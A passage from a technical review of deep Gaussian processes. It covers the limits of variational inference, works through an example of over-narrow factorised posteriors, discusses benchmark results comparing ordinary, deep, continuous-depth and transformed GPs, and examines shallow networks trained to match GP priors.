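The No-U-Turn sampler is too slow for large datasets because the computation it needs in these models grows with the cube of the number of training points. Most work on deep GPs instead uses variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. Salimbeni and Deisenroth developed a widely used version in *Doubly Stochastic Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes* (2017). Agrawal and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that deep GPs can outperform ordinary ones on various regression and classification tasks.

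Benchmarks of this kind compare models with different covariances, so they don't separate the effects of depth as the matched experiment does. Pleiss and Cunningham note that Salimbeni and Deisenroth used at least 30 units per layer. A deep GP with layers that wide can be close to its Gaussian limit, so a better score might come from a better kernel rather than from the kernel's randomness.

The approximation can also hide the effects of depth. *Inter-domain Deep Gaussian Processes* (2020) explains that the method summarises each layer by its values at a limited set of inducing points. It gives these values a Gaussian distribution and treats different layers as independent in the posterior. The rest of the model stays exact given the inducing values.

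An approximate posterior that treats the weights of different layers as independent can be much too narrow. Suppose each of two layers only multiplies its input by a number, a in the first layer and b in the second, and both numbers have standard Gaussian priors. If the data determine that ab is 1 to within about 0.01, the pairs (1, 1) and (½, 2) both fit. The prior density at the second pair is about a third of that at the first, so the true posterior includes both, and many pairs in between. An approximation with independent a and b that included both pairs would also include (½, 1), whose product is only ½. To keep the product close to 1 when both means are 1, the standard deviations of a and b can only be about 0.007.

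The approximate posterior over the first layer therefore becomes far too narrow. In a nonlinear deep GP, the first layer determines which inputs the second treats as similar, so the approximation may lose most of the average over kernels that distinguishes a deep GP from an ordinary one. A deep GP fitted this way could score poorly because of the approximation, even if its prior suits the data well.

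### Recent deep GP benchmarks

Li and colleagues used variational inference to fit ordinary, deep and continuous-depth GPs to six regression datasets. The table gives the negative test log-likelihood, so lower is better. The first three datasets are artificial, and the last three are small samples of real ones. The transformed GP in the last column is a single GP whose output passes through a learned invertible function.

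| Dataset | Ordinary GP | Plain deep GP | Residual deep GP | Continuous-depth GP (CDGP) | Transformed GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed | 0.501 | 0.536 | 0.490 | 0.355 | 0.258 |
| Input-dependent noise | 1.253 | 1.442 | 1.254 | 1.285 | 1.326 |
| Nonstationary | 0.987 | 1.125 | 1.032 | 0.979 | 0.897 |
| SARCOS | 1.470 | 1.470 | 0.440 | 0.376 | 0.707 |
| Bike rentals | 1.605 | 1.800 | 1.605 | 1.585 | 1.519 |
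| Household energy | 1.211 | 1.218 | 1.232 | 1.223 | 1.257 |

The plain deep GP never does better than the ordinary GP, and on four datasets it is clearly worse. Pleiss and Cunningham found the opposite with matched covariances and a sampler. The prior is unlikely to fully explain the deep GP's worse results, because a deep GP with enough units per layer can behave much like an ordinary one if its inner layers have very long length scales, which make their draws nearly linear. Well-tuned training should therefore have found a solution about as good as the ordinary GP.

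On SARCOS, even the ordinary GP seems to have failed. A Gaussian prediction with a constant standard deviation equal to the model's root mean squared error, 1.051, has a negative log-likelihood of 1.47, the same as the score in the table. If the targets have variance one, the model did no better than always predicting their average. The large improvement from the residual and continuous-depth models therefore shows that their training worked, but not that fitting the data requires a deep prior.

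On the datasets other than SARCOS, the residual deep GP performs about as well as the ordinary GP or slightly worse, apart from a small gain on the heavy-tailed data. CDGP has a clear advantage on the heavy-tailed data and a small one on bike rentals. The transformed GP, which doesn't stack GPs, beats CDGP on both. On those two datasets, a non-Gaussian output may help more than a learned representation of the input.

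The choice of score also matters. On bike rentals, FlowDGP, the other continuous-depth model, had the lowest root mean squared error of all the models, 0.934 compared with 1.162 for the ordinary GP. But its negative log-likelihood was worse, 1.868 compared with 1.605, because its error bars were worse.

### A shallow network trained to match a prior

Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2024), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, asked whether a network needs depth to reproduce a chosen prior. They trained the activation function and weight variances of a network with one wide hidden layer so that random draws from it would resemble draws from a given GP. This is a numerical version of the designed activations described earlier. They compared their method with an earlier one by Tran and colleagues, which tunes the weight priors of a network with three layers of 50 tanh units.

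The target was a GP on one input with a squared-exponential kernel. The shallow network's prior was closer to it, at a Wasserstein distance of 7.0, than the priors of three versions of the deeper network, at 7.5 to 8.1. After conditioning on data, the shallow network's posterior was farther from the GP's posterior, at 10.8, than the deeper networks' posteriors were, at 5.6 to 6.8. Sendera and colleagues write that their method does as well or better for both the prior and the posterior, but in their table the shallow posterior is the worst of the four on all eleven measures.

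Two models with identical priors and the same noise have identical posteriors. The shallow network's poor result therefore comes either from remaining differences between the priors, which the data can magnify, or from errors in sampling the posterior. The result doesn't show that one hidden layer can't represent this prior. The target is also an ordinary GP, so the experiment can't show whether a shallow network could approximate a prior with a random kernel.

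A second experiment, on classification with two inputs, showed how much the method of inference can matter. It used a shallow network with an activation derived to match a Matérn kernel, from a standard family of GP kernels. With dropout, an approximation to the posterior that takes little compute, the average prediction had an L2 error of 0.28 relative to the GP. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is slower but more accurate, the error was 0.16 or 0.09, depending on the weight variances.
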